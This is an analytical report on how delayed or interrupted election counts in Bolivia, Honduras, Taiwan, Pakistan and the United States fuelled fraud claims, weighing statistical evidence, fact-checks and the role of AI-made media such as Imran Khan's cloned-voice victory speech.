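Critics said the government had used the interruption to tamper with the results, while others blamed incompetence. The government replied that it had never intended to take the preliminary count to 100 per cent. The Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body observing the election, greatly strengthened the critics' case on the evening of 21 October when it expressed "deep concern and surprise" at a "drastic and hard-to-explain" change in the trend. Protests broke out across the country.

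The OAS repeated the concern in a preliminary audit report on 10 November, and Morales agreed that afternoon to hold a new election. Hours later the heads of the military and the police asked him to resign, and he flew to Mexico. Within a week, security forces killed 20 of his supporters in two incidents. His former economy minister, Luis Arce, won the new election in October 2020 with 55.1 per cent of the vote.

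### Why Morales gained as the count went on

Bolivia randomly selects vote counters from the voters registered at each booth. Where voters had little schooling, the counters usually did too, and Idrobo and colleagues expected them to finish slightly later. Voters with less education also favoured Morales. Small delays mattered because results arrived so quickly. Nearly all booths reported between 4:30 and 9 p.m., and at the busiest time a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th percentile to the 46th in order of arrival.

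Morales's average lead rose from almost nothing in the early booths to about 40 points in the last ones, so a 20-point lead among the final 17 per cent was unremarkable. The trend was much flatter once the researchers allowed for education, region and how rural each area was. This is good evidence that late booths had different voters, but weaker evidence that their counters were slower, because the researchers measured education by municipality and did not observe how quickly anyone worked.

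The overnight pause also affected the order in which results entered the preliminary count. An operator at each polling place photographed the tally sheets and sent the pictures and totals through a phone app. Staff at a central office retyped the totals from each picture, and a result entered the count only if the two versions matched. Staff drew the pictures at random from those waiting, which had little effect on the order while they kept up with arrivals. But pictures kept arriving after staff stopped at 8:07 p.m., so the next day they drew from a large mixed pile.

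Suppose, in an example adapted from the study, that 100 tally sheets arrive and the president's share rises steadily from 10 per cent on the first to 59.5 per cent on the last. Staff verify the first 50 in order, ending with a sheet that gives him 34.5 per cent, and stop for the night. The next day they verify the other 50 in random order, and his share on those averages about 47 per cent. On a chart, his share jumps by almost 13 points overnight, though no one has altered a sheet.

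The pause did produce a jump in the real data, which would have alarmed anyone who expected an honest count to move smoothly. Idrobo and colleagues call the belief that an early lead should last the "early-count mirage". Expectations of an honest count can also conflict. After Mexico's close presidential election in 2006, the losing candidate found it suspicious that the lead had changed hands so rarely. In Peru in 2021, the count shifted towards the left as rural votes came in, then towards the right in the last 3 per cent, because votes from abroad arrived by diplomatic pouch.

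### The dispute over the statistics

The OAS's final audit report described a "massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count", without which Morales would have missed the ten-point lead. The report did not rely on the overnight jump. The count reached 95 per cent at 8:04 p.m., after the authority had stopped publishing but before staff stopped verifying. The auditors acknowledged that the 95 per cent cut-off was arbitrary.

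To draw its chart, the OAS averaged each result with its neighbours, separately on each side of the 95 per cent mark. This method is inaccurate at an edge, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Morales's share was rising, so the average was too low just before the mark and too high just after it, which created a step in the chart. When Idrobo and colleagues replaced the flat averages with short sloping lines and changed nothing else, the step disappeared. The OAS had also left out the 4.4 per cent of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it said it had included them.

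Idrobo and colleagues then tested formally for a jump in Morales's vote share at 95 per cent. They estimated a jump of 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.4 to +7.3, so the data are consistent with no jump. But the interval is wide. If Morales had gained 7.3 points at Mesa's expense throughout the last 5 per cent of the vote, the national margin would have moved by about 0.7 points, more than the 0.57 by which he cleared the threshold. The test therefore removes the OAS's evidence of a surge but does not prove that nobody tampered with late results. Idrobo and colleagues say they have not established the absence of fraud.

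A second OAS chart used the slower, legally definitive count and showed Morales's share climbing steeply at the end. The OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m. The economist David Rosnick noticed the mistake after the OAS released its data and code. The climb disappears when the times are sorted chronologically.

The political science site *Good Authority* published a defence of the OAS finding, *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why*. The article separated the results by department, the country's largest administrative unit. Three of the nine departments had finished reporting before the 95 per cent mark, so it compared Morales's support before and after that mark in the other six. A pattern shared by several departments would make it less likely that one unusual region was responsible. But a department contains both cities and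 remote villages, so booths that reported later could have favoured Morales in all six.

The main academic case for fraud comes from the economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover. In 2019 they compared booths at the same polling place and found that Morales did better in those that reported after publication stopped. They attributed the difference to fraud because booths at the same polling place should have similar voters. Idrobo and colleagues answered that Bolivia assigns voters to booths by surname. Surnames are linked to ethnicity, which is linked to both education and support for Morales. Within polling places, there was also a slight trend towards Morales throughout the evening, and the unusual difference disappeared once they accounted for it.

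Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, expanded their case with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Morales's vote with the change in something the alleged fraud should not have affected, such as the votes in the 2016 referendum. If voters at late booths had always leaned towards Morales, the referendum results should show the same lean. Escobari and Hoover still found a statistically significant gain for Morales's party and a loss for Mesa's. This is a better argument than the OAS's because it addresses the objection that late booths have different voters.

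However, the method works only if the two series were moving in parallel before the interruption. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, objected that they were already converging, so some of the later difference would have appeared anyway. Rosnick (2022) reported that Escobari and Hoover's methods detect fraud even where none exists. Escobari and Hoover nevertheless published their analysis in *World Development* as *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud* (2024), so the dispute continued for years after the crisis. The critics have the stronger case on the OAS charts because they can identify the exact step that produced each pattern.

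The OAS auditors also made allegations unrelated to the vote trend. They said that results data had passed through servers outside the official system and that some tally sheets carried forged signatures. Correcting a chart does not refute these allegations, which investigators would have to check against the servers and the sheets. Forged sheets would not prove that fraud had pushed Morales's lead past ten points unless they involved enough votes. The trend still mattered a great deal politically. When an opposition committee in Santa Cruz drafted a resignation letter for Morales to sign, the first reason it listed was the "inexplicable change in the vote trend".

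### Twenty-four days in Honduras

Honduras's 2017 count was also interrupted. The electoral authority halted it for 36 hours with 57 per cent of votes in and the challenger, Salvador Nasralla, five points ahead, according to *A quantitative analysis of the 2017 Honduran election* (2018). The incumbent went on to win by 1.3 points, and his supporters attributed the swing to rural votes arriving later. The OAS said that the same swing had occurred in every department. Idrobo and colleagues do not conclude that the election was clean, but they found that the OAS's departmental charts appear to repeat the national trend with different times on the horizontal axis.

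In 2025 Nasralla ran again, for the Liberal Party, against Nasry Asfura of the National Party and Rixi Moncada of the ruling party, LIBRE. Each party had one of the three seats on the National Electoral Council. According to CEPR's *An Assessment of the Honduras 2025 Elections*, LIBRE said beforehand that the other two parties would use their majority on the council to commit fraud, and those parties accused LIBRE of planning to alter the results through Congress. International IDEA's *Protecting Elections in Honduras* (2026) notes that the council ran nationwide simulations of the results system to answer such accusations. But conspiracy theories about fraud were already widespread online by 2 December, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2025). The distrust began before the wait for results, which then gave people much more to be suspicious about.

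The EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2025 Final Report* gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | First results appear four hours after polls close, an hour past the legal deadline, from 34% of presidential tally sheets |
| 1 December | The contractor finds 16,708 tally sheets that arrived overnight but never entered the totals |
| 3 December | Software errors halt the checking of figures against tally sheets |
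| 4 December | Asfura takes the lead for good, after two changes of leader |
| 9 December | Checking resumes |
| 18 December | Recounts begin, four days late |
| 20 December | The council drops a rule that let one member block corrections |
| 24 December | The council declares Asfura the winner |

The missing tally sheets came from all three of the day's elections, and 3,880 were presidential. The servers could not process the sheets fast enough. Otherwise, the council could have counted more than 75 per cent of presidential sheets by the morning, a record for Honduras. The public results page also kept crashing. The contractor, which said the page received about 2.7 million visits each time it came back, blocked all traffic from abroad.

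The EU mission estimated that the software used to read handwritten figures from the tally sheets was right less than half the time. Polling staff therefore had to correct most figures by hand, and they missed some. The parties received the uncorrected data, and several complained, often correctly, that the files showed fewer votes for them than the paper sheets did, but they were wrong to call this fraud. LIBRE's council member then blocked the corrections for more than a week, and staff did not fix the presidential figures until 22 and 23 December.

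Party-appointed staff obstructed the recounts that followed. Recounting a single polling station's ballots took up to 12 hours instead of the planned 45 minutes, which the EU mission blamed on deliberate delays by staff from LIBRE and the Liberals. Its observers also saw staff from different parties agree to enter zeros for a polling station without recounting its ballots.

The council explained little of this. After election night, its three members never presented preliminary results together again, and they sometimes gave conflicting accounts on their personal social media pages. One of them, Cossette López, said publicly that the preliminary system had no legal force and existed only to inform people, according to CESPAD's *Elecciones 2025 analisis critico y propuesta de reforma* (2026). She was correct, but people had no other official figures.

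Asfura won by about 27,000 votes, three-quarters of a percentage point. The council declared him the winner with 347 polling stations still missing from the count. At the average of about 195 valid votes per station, these held some 68,000 votes. Nasralla would have needed to win them by about 40 points to overtake Asfura, which was possible but unlikely in such an even race. A network of Honduran observers had also checked results from a sample of polling stations and published the main trends two days after the vote. A sample cannot reliably settle so small a gap, but it can expose large-scale changes to the totals. An anti-corruption group added up nearly all the tally sheets, and the official result agreed with both checks. The EU mission concluded that the failures had not affected the integrity of the results.

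### Who alleged fraud, and when

US President Donald Trump had endorsed Asfura before the vote. Within about two days of the vote, when Asfura led by only 515 votes, Trump alleged without evidence that Honduras was committing fraud.

LIBRE, whose candidate was a distant third, alleged fraud from early on, and the Liberals did so later. Drop Site News' *Honduras Plunges Into Post-Election Turmoil* reported that on 4 December Marlon Ochoa, LIBRE's member of the electoral council, accused his two colleagues of "monumental electoral fraud". That day Asfura retook the lead from Nasralla, by 40.06 to 39.74 per cent. MercoPress' *Honduras* (2025) reported Nasralla's own complaints of vote manipulation the next morning. This timing fits the idea that losing prompts claims of fraud more than waiting does, since Nasralla had already waited through several days of failures.

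On 7 December Moncada rejected the election and demanded that it be annulled, and her party called for marches and strikes, according to Atlas News' *Honduras candidata no reconoce resultados* (2025). In January, after the declaration, the outgoing president, Xiomara Castro of LIBRE, ordered a recount, which the head of the council rejected as "unconstitutional and illegal", Digital Journal reported.

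### Little evidence of AI fakes about the count

AI-made material was common in the Honduran campaign, but there is little public evidence of fakes about the count. The EU mission found 318 AI-generated items on five platforms, including 187 altered videos and 122 deepfakes. It singled out at least 11 sophisticated deepfakes that impersonated candidates, officials, journalists or news outlets. Only 20 of the 318 carried a watermark identifying them as AI-made. The mission monitored social media before and after the vote but did not publish a breakdown by date, so its figures do not show how many items appeared during the 24-day wait. Published fact-checks do not establish that any particular AI fake spread in those weeks either.

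The best-known case came in late October, a month before the vote. A government official presented audio recordings in which opposition figures, supposedly including the National Party politician Tomás Zambrano, plotted to manipulate the election. Zambrano said they were AI fabrications. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Causes Political Scandal in Honduras* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the recordings as deepfakes, but its summary is based on press coverage and partly written by AI. The EU mission says only that many people questioned their authenticity. The recordings may have been fake, or a politician may have dismissed a real recording by claiming it was a deepfake.

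Trump's posts endorsing Asfura were authentic, but before the vote an undisclosed group paid for Facebook advertisements that questioned whether they were real.

### False rumour and reasonable doubt

Many of the claims made during these counts were true, and others were reasonable until better evidence arrived. The table separates some of them.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Bolivia's authority stopped publishing at a critical moment | True |
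| Someone could have altered results during the pause | A reasonable suspicion, which needed an independent check |
| The late change in trend proves fraud in Bolivia | Unsupported, since slower booths and the overnight pause can explain it |
| Honduras left thousands of tally sheets out of its early totals | True, and staff later added them |
| Honduran prosecutors were about to detain two council members | Credible enough for both to go into hiding, but no warrants followed |
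| Someone sabotaged the Honduran recount | True of some party-appointed staff |
| Fraud by the electoral council gave Asfura his victory | Unsupported, and contradicted by two independent tallies |

A system failure justifies more doubt than an ordinary slow count because it gives people less reason to trust the electoral authority, but it does not show who benefited. The Honduran failures delayed the counting of everyone's votes, and some of the worst obstruction came from representatives of the parties alleging fraud. Those parties' supporters had good reason to suspect sabotage, but their leaders blamed the wrong people for much of it.

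How long a doubt stays reasonable depends on what people can check. On 1 December, a Honduran who heard about missing tally sheets had good reason to worry. By 24 December, the parties had long had scans of the sheets and two outside tallies agreed with the council's, so anyone still claiming that the council had stolen the presidency needed to show which sheets were false. Bolivians also had a second source, the definitive count, within five days of the vote. But by then the OAS had declared the trend hard to explain, and few people could test that claim. Idrobo and colleagues finished their paper in January 2022, more than two years after Morales resigned.

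Bolivia also shows that a false or unproven claim about a count can come from an established election observer as well as from anonymous accounts or partisan broadcasters. The OAS had observers in the country, access to the data and a reputation for neutrality. Its first statement came about a day after the polls closed, before anyone had modelled how the count should have progressed. That evening, observers could reasonably have asked why publication had stopped and demanded the tally sheets, but they did not yet have grounds to call the trend inexplicable.

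## A same-night count in Taiwan and a delayed one in Pakistan, 2024

Bolivia and Honduras had both long waits and real failures, so it is hard to tell what effect the waiting had by itself. Two elections a month apart in 2024 allow a rough comparison. Taiwan voted for a president on 13 January and knew the winner that evening. Pakistan voted for a parliament on 8 February, and its election commission missed its own deadline for the results. Taiwan still had far more videos alleging a rigged count than in earlier elections, which would be surprising if waiting were the main cause of rumours. The videos spread as the losing candidates were conceding and for about a week afterwards.

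### Counting aloud

Taiwan has no postal voting. When polls close at 4 p.m., each polling station becomes a counting station, and any citizen may come in to watch and film. *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* (Li, 2024), an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes how workers display each paper ballot, call out the vote and record it while party-appointed scrutineers look on. Before reporting a result, staff compare the number of ballots counted with the numbers issued and left over.

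Poll workers in Taiwan record each vote as one stroke of the character 正, which has five strokes. A tally sheet has room for 20 characters, or 100 votes, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【事實釐清】網傳記票單擷圖「藍綠灌票?現場抓包後,藍綠才各扣回100票」?* (2024). Miscounting the full sheets by one therefore makes the total wrong by exactly 100, which looks deliberate to anyone who doesn't know how the sheets work.

Lai Ching-te of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won with 40.1 per cent of the vote, ahead of Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT) with 33.5 per cent and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) with 26.5 per cent. PBS reported that Ko was popular with young voters and had attracted so much attention online that many people thought he might win. When he came third, his supporters did much of the sharing of false rumours.

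### Twenty-eight clips

On 14 January a compilation of 28 clips and pictures from polling stations appeared on YouTube, presented as proof of fraud. It had 2.05 million views by the time Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【易生誤解】網傳影片「這不是作票!什麼才是作票」?* (2024) examined it clip by clip. The centre, a non-profit journalism organisation, traced 16 of the 28 to specific polling stations by questioning local election commissions, polling staff and scrutineers. It could not locate the other 12, which were too short or had too few clues.

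Two of the 16 showed the loose cardboard base of a ballot box, which the compilation called a secret compartment. The centre described the other 14 as ordinary errors that staff or observers had corrected on the spot, but its own details don't fully fit that description. In New Taipei, a copying error gave Ko's party no party-list votes at one station instead of 205, and it stood until the city's election commission noticed. In Nantou, workers broke the rules by sorting the party-list ballots before recording them instead of calling out each one. The totals there matched, but the county commission could only promise to do better next time.

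The table covers six of the claims that the centre or the election commission explained, not all of them from the compilation.

| What the clip or picture seemed to show | What had happened | Kind of material |
|---|---|---|
| A secret compartment in a Pingtung ballot box | An observer had pressed on the seal and probably dislodged the loose base | Genuine but misread |
| Officials in Hsinchu taking back 100 votes each from Lai and Hou | A worker had added 100 too many to both, and an observer objected | Real mistake, corrected |
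| A worker in Changhua marking Hou's votes for Lai | He did, until observers pointed it out | Real mistake, with the correction missing |
| Workers in New Taipei ignoring calls for "number one", Ko's number | Some of the calls came from a legislative count nearby | Genuine but misread |
| A worker in New Taipei taking ballots from a black bag | He was counting unused ballots because observers had asked for the figure | Genuine but misread, with a visible cut |
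| A worker in Tainan marking Ko's vote for Lai | Two cuts interrupt the sequence | Edited |

Staff would have caught the Hsinchu error in the final check. The three candidates' correct totals at that station add up to 862 and the mistaken ones to 1,062, so the tally would have shown 200 more votes than voters.

Only a few clips were edited. The Central Election Commission's *網傳投開票所影片澄清說明* (2024), issued two days after the vote, pointed out two cuts in the Tainan clip. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳開票影片「總統選票從大黑包拿出來,這是作票」?* (2024) reported that the black-bag clip jumps after about 20 seconds but shows a real scene. The commission also suspected editing in the Changhua clip but seems to have been wrong. Two scrutineers from the station told the centre that the worker really had marked the wrong candidate. When officials wrongly suggest that a real clip is doctored, the people who filmed it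 have a fair reason to distrust the next denial.

The legislative count had caused the same confusion in 2020. A video from election night that year showed a worker marking votes for candidate number three while a voice called "number two". Fact-checkers solved it quickly because the voice also called "number four", and only three people were running for president. 陳, 吳 and 邱 (2024) recalled the case in *【謠言風向球】開票之夜民主當家 全民抓漏錯假訊息* on the eve of the next count.

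Fact-checkers reported no AI-made footage of the count, but AI did appear in the campaign before it. 陳 and colleagues found people using AI-generated picture cards to repackage old stories about vote-rigging, including one in which an American technical team helps the DPP control the ballot boxes. The AI videos described in *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) mostly put invented words into politicians' mouths or used artificial presenters to repeat gossip about them. After polls closed, real videos of the count that looked suspicious were available.

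Cofacts' *2024國民黨、民進黨作票證據大集合,請大家轉傳* (2024), a review on a crowd-sourced fact-checking site, was more critical of the same 28 clips. It too found no proof of fraud, but it considered two clips fairly serious because a worker seemed to record votes without anyone drawing a ballot. Only one of those two showed which station it came from. In four others, workers failed to display the ballots properly. These are legitimate complaints about how officials ran the count. But people who already suspected fraud chose the clips, so finding out whether the errors favoured one candidate would take a random sample of polling stations.

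### Who spread the videos, and how fast the answers came

The two most prominent promoters were the online personalities Alisasa, who supported Ko, and Bit King. Alisasa posted clips on the evening of the count. Bit King's channel published the compilation, which members of vote-watching groups had put together overnight, and asked viewers for donations. The clips moved from TikTok and YouTube to Facebook and the messaging app LINE. Li found it hard to say who had first presented them as showing fraud, but thought people inside the polling stations had filmed many of them. The story appeared on Chinese social media after it had spread in Taiwan, according to Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch*.

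Distrust of the count predated the clips. Nearly half the fraud claims that the centre debunked in the weeks before the vote repeated or resembled ones from earlier elections, such as special ink or ballot boxes with secret openings. Summer Chen, the centre's chief editor, told Radio Free Asia that parties often recruit supporters to watch the count by suggesting that someone may cheat. The volunteers then film whatever looks odd. Some of them caught real errors, including the one in Hsinchu. Open counting therefore led to rumours, but it also allowed errors to be corrected and gave fact-checkers their evidence.

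Taiwan FactCheck Center published three fact-checks on election night and two the next day, according to its *【2024/1/15-2024/1/21】闢謠TOP10* (2024). In Pingtung, a local official saw the ballot-box video spreading and began his own inquiry the morning after the vote, so he could explain it when a reporter called. The national commission held a press conference on Monday, two days after the vote. The centre's full account of the compilation is dated 31 January, when few people were still arguing about it.

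TVBS News' *Taiwan’s CEC fights back against election fraud rumors* (2024) reported that the commission asked prosecutors and police on 17 January to investigate the rumours. Radio Free Asia described what the commission sent them as 25 instances of possible voter fraud, but Ma and Moon's *Taiwan Officials Refute Accusations of Election Fraud* described it as 25 cases against people who had alleged fraud. Ma and Moon's account fits the commission's request better.

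Ko conceded on election night, but on 16 January he relayed his supporters' accusations and said that so many mistakes had naturally raised questions. The next day he said large-scale fraud was unlikely in a mature democracy, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. His party's legislators still held a press conference to show videos of mistakes, according to VOA Learning English. No candidate disputed the result.

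*Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos during the 2024 Taiwan Election on YouTube* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) covers 5,641 videos from 94 party-aligned and neutral accounts. Only 170, or 3 per cent, discussed voter fraud, mostly between 13 and 19 January. Over half (88) came from accounts aligned with the DPP, which tended to refute the claims and were busiest on 18 January, five days after the result. The study therefore measures how much people talked about fraud, not how many believed in it. It also misses anything users removed before the researchers downloaded the videos in August, and Alisasa had deleted material after the fact-checks, according to a Taipei Times (2024) editorial.

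Li credits the open count, the fact-checkers and several sceptical YouTubers with containing the rumours. They probably helped, but the 6.6-point margin and the quick concessions would also have weakened the rumours. The centre itself was less positive at the time, writing that the rumours had left supporters of different parties abusing one another a week after the vote.

### A slow count in the same system

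Taiwan has since had a much slower count under similar rules. In local elections on 28 November 2026, the count for head of Yunlin county took more than seven hours. Liu Chien-kuo of the DPP beat Chang Chia-chun of the KMT by 173 votes. The KMT complained that Chang had led by 863 votes before falling behind, and that more than 100 of the county's 638 stations had revised figures they had already confirmed, according to 黃 (2026) in the Newtalk news report *雲林縣長驗票估下週啟動 藍營律師揭選舉無效之訴變數*.

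The KMT's comparison with Taipei, which had four times as many voters but finished in six and a quarter hours, is a weak part of its case. Polling stations count at the same time, so a county finishes when its slowest station does, however many people voted. 黃 (2026) explained in *雲林驗票2本名冊未尋獲 縣長票袋已找回* that officials traced the delay to a station that had entered some county council votes twice.

That error did not affect the race between Liu and Chang, so it cannot explain why the lead changed. According to the KMT, polling staff said that voters had put ballots for the county race into the council boxes by mistake. The party asked why most of the misplaced ballots were for Liu, whose total rose by more than 900. An unusual group of stations might account for the imbalance, but the question was reasonable, and examining the ballots could answer it.

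The next day, court officers sealing the ballots for a recount could not find two bags containing about 2,000 of them. The bags turned up a couple of hours later among the council ballots. Two voter lists and three bags of unused ballots were still missing that night. By 3 December, searchers had found two of those three bags but neither list.

*選務爭議 民眾黨批游盈隆以「謠言」回應質疑* (周, 2026) reported that You Ying-lung, who chairs the Central Election Commission, told reporters on 30 November that any news without official confirmation was a rumour. That definition would include the reports of missing voter lists, which were true. Ko's party responded by bringing up 2024, saying that prosecutors had declined to charge Alisasa and more than 20 others, and that the commission had admitted flaws only afterwards. This is the party's own account, but it suggests that threatening people with prosecution left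 a grievance that lasted nearly three years. The recount is due to begin on 7 December.

Comparing Yunlin with 2024 doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because the slow count was also extremely close and contained real mistakes. In 2024, people became suspicious without having to wait.

AI was a small part of the disinformation that police recorded in 2026. *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026) reports that they handled 316 cases and found 21 deepfakes. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that they had already handled 251 of the cases by 16 November, so at most 65 could have concerned the count. Taiwanese law lets a candidate who obtains a police analysis of a suspected deepfake ask platforms to take it down. It has no equivalent for other false claims, so it would not have covered a genuine clip of a polling station with "fraud" written over it.

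### Pakistan's missing results

In Pakistan, the best-known victory claim of the count came from Imran Khan, a former prime minister who had been in prison since August 2023. A court had stripped his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), of its electoral symbol, so its candidates had to stand as independents, as Maginative explained. In the week before the vote, internet providers blocked two PTI websites and Fact Focus, a fact-checking site, according to measurements that Global Voices (2024) cited. On polling day the government suspended mobile phone services nationwide, citing security after deadly bombings the day before.

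Officials later blamed poor connectivity for the late results, so the government may have caused part of the delay. The Standard (2024) reported that on Friday 9 February, the day after the vote, the commission's deadline had passed and a little over ten seats still had no result. Official tables also had no line for PTI. They listed independents, some of whom had no connection to Khan, so even a completed count would not have shown voters directly how his party had done.

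Khan's rival Nawaz Sharif, who led the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz, was first to claim victory, in a speech in Lahore, although his party had fewer seats than the independents. He also proposed a coalition. Khan's reply appeared on his X account overnight. Aaj News' *‘London plan’ failed, says ex-PM Imran Khan in AI generated victory speech* quoted him calling Sharif a person with a "low IQ" for declaring victory while his party was behind.

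Different sentences gave different seat totals for Khan. The table compares his side's claims with the official figures, using reports from The Tribune (2024), Aaj News, 24 News HD's *AI-generated PTI video has Imran Khan claiming victory in elections* (2024) and Benzinga's *Pakistan's Former PM Imran Khan Uses AI To Deliver Victory Speech*.

| Source of the figure | Seats, out of 266 |
|---|---:|
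| Khan's speech, "before rigging" | More than 150 |
| Khan's speech, according to Form 45 | More than 170 |
| PTI's English post on 10 February, according to Form 45 | 180 |
| Election commission on 9 February, all independents | 99 |
| Later results, all independents | 101 |

Form 45 is the sheet on which each polling station records its result. Candidates' agents can obtain copies, so a party can add up its own totals and compare them with the official result for each constituency. PTI argued that officials had changed the outcome after the polling stations reported. If the figure of 180 seats was right, the party had lost at least 79 that way. It also spoke of a two-thirds majority, which would have required 178 of the 266 seats, so the figure of 170 would have fallen short.

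The official count supports part of Khan's claim, because independents won more seats than any party. The larger claim needed proof from each disputed constituency, and PTI's post gave only a total. Late results and a phone shutdown were good reasons to demand the forms, but they did not show what the forms contained. Unlike the outside tally in Honduras, the figure of 180 was added up by PTI itself and favoured PTI.

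Sharif's brother Shehbaz became prime minister in March 2024 at the head of a coalition, and PTI took its complaints to election tribunals. The tribunals hear disputes one constituency at a time, so they are slow to test a claim about 79 seats.

### A victory speech with an AI label

PTI's Urdu caption said that artificial intelligence had produced Khan's speech, according to a translation in DailyAI's *Ex-Pakistan Prime Minister Imran Khan declares election victory in AI form* (2024), and the caption on the English version called it an "AI version". The video combined genuine footage of Khan from the previous year with a synthetic voice. It was the fourth such video. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* reported that for the first, in December 2023, Khan sent out shorthand notes, lawyers expanded them and the party ran the text through a voice-cloning tool.

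Anyone who read the caption knew that Khan had not spoken the words aloud, but they could still come away believing that PTI had won two-thirds of the seats. This kind of label shows how a recording was made, which is what most deepfake rules cover, but not whether the claim in it is true. Sharif claimed victory before the results were complete, but he spoke in person and in his own voice, so no test for synthetic media would have flagged his speech.

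The AI-cloned voice let Khan answer his rival from prison within about a day, in a form that supporters would recognise and news organisations around the world would report. Without AI, PTI could have posted his statement as text or had a colleague read it out. It is not known whether the cloned voice persuaded more people than a written statement would have.

The label could also be lost, because the wording that news reports quoted was in the post captions, and anyone could download the clip and send it on without them. Once supporters are used to hearing their leader through a cloned voice, its sound no longer helps them spot an impostor. In February 2024, the message's appearance on Khan's own account was better evidence that it came from his side. A forger with the same software could have copied the voice and the caption, but would have needed access to the account to post it there.

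## The US presidential election of 2024: fraud claims that faded with the result

Taiwan had rumours even though its result came quickly. In the United States in November 2024, most claims of fraud stopped within hours of the polls closing, although officials went on counting for weeks. By then Donald Trump had clearly beaten Kamala Harris, and most of the people who had spent months predicting a stolen election were his supporters. The government had instead prepared for foreign fakes aimed at a long and uncertain count.

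### What officials expected

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), a memo declassified three weeks before the vote, covers the time from the close of polls to the inauguration. The council expected China, Iran and Russia to spread false stories about the election throughout, especially if they disliked the result. It thought they would probably not try to change the vote totals, since they almost certainly could not alter a federal result without being caught. But they could exploit "the period of uncertainty before results are finalized" to lie about the count, and use hacking to make the lies more believable.

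Several of the council's scenarios involved AI. A foreign government might circulate false images of election officials tampering with votes, clone someone's voice, or insert AI-altered material into a livestream. These were possibilities based on past behaviour. The agencies had no reports of a specific plan as of 1 October, according to the excerpts in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Foreign Threats to Elections*. One precedent was a website with death threats against US election officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) attributed it to Iran in its *Election Security Update* (2024) and dated it to December 2020, a month after that year's vote.

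In the last two weeks of the campaign, ODNI, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA blamed Russian influence actors for three fabricated videos. On 25 October, ODNI (2024) described one that showed someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania. A week later, it described another, in which supposed Haitians said they were voting illegally in Georgia. The third was a false interview about fake overseas ballots in Arizona. In a statement that CISA (2024) released about that video the day before the vote, the agencies said they expected more fabrications "in the days and weeks after polls close".

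The known videos needed little or no AI. In *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reported that the main foreign operations relied more on actors in staged scenes than on AI. The videos also repeated accusations that already had an American audience. *Being Sensemakers* (Tomson, Starbird and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Trump claimed in a post on 23 September that Democrats would cheat with overseas ballots. His party then sued over such ballots in Michigan and North Carolina. The false Arizona interview appeared about six weeks after his post.

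### Election Day and the night after it

On the morning of 5 November, a software error stopped tabulators from scanning ballots across Cambria County, Pennsylvania, which Trump had won easily in the two previous elections. Voters left their ballots in lockboxes to be counted later, and a court extended voting until 10 p.m. People on X soon hinted that someone had deliberately caused the fault, and some urged voters to stay in line and avoid the lockboxes. The University of Washington researchers who had studied earlier elections saw a repeat of the "Box 3" rumour in Maricopa County. The Center for an Informed Public's *Rapid Research Memo November 5* said that entirely fabricated images and videos tended to be rare but might increase that day while fact-checkers were busy.

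That afternoon Trump posted that there was talk of "massive CHEATING" in Philadelphia and that police were coming. The police, the district attorney and a Republican city commissioner all said they did not know what he was referring to, according to *Trump said ‘cheating’ was happening in Pennsylvania. Then he won. Now what?* (Sherman and Swann, 2024). The table combines Sherman and Swann's timings with those of the University of Washington team.

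| Eastern time, 5–6 November | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 a.m. | Rumours about Pennsylvania's tabulators begin to spread on X |
| About 9:45 p.m. | Posts about the state's machine errors have fallen below 100 |
| 1:08 a.m. | The activist James O'Keefe claims that a Pennsylvania election judge may have counted ballots illegally |
| 1:23 a.m. | Steven Crowder reports "mysterious" trucks bringing ballots to Philadelphia |
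| About 1:30 a.m. | An X user asks how Joe Biden could have won 81 million votes in 2020 |
| 1:45 a.m. | Crowder celebrates Trump's victory and drops the trucks |
| By about 2 a.m. | News organisations project that Trump has won Pennsylvania, and O'Keefe stops alleging fraud |

Crowder had also promoted the Detroit wagon story four years earlier. This time he stopped talking about the trucks after 22 minutes, though no one had explained them.

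CBS News' *When Trump's victory became clear, online claims of election fraud quieted* (2024) describes a similar drop in a group on X that Elon Musk's political action committee set up to collect fraud reports. Its nearly 65,000 members shared hundreds of posts an hour from the opening of the polls until Trump's projected win in Pennsylvania, then posted far less. Max Read of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, told CBS that such claims are "stage setting" for disputing an unfavourable result, and that people stop making them once they are no longer needed. His team found that mentions of voting machines in Pennsylvania and Michigan rose sharply on the afternoon of election day and had almost disappeared by the next morning.

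The machine rumours support Read's view less strongly than Musk's group does. They had mostly faded by 9:45 p.m., hours before anyone projected a winner in Pennsylvania, and a broken scanner is most alarming while people are queuing to use it. But the aftermath of similar trouble in Maricopa County in 2022 does fit his view. The Republican candidate lost there, and claims that the failure was deliberate fuelled a lawsuit challenging the result. CBS News reported that the lawsuit was later dismissed.

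Many Trump supporters on Truth Social, Telegram and similar platforms decided that Democrats had tried to cheat but that Trump's lead was "too big to rig", according to the Center for Informed Public's *Rapid Research Memo November 8* (2024). They still believed there had been an attempt to cheat but were no longer very interested in proving it.

### Rumours that outlasted the result

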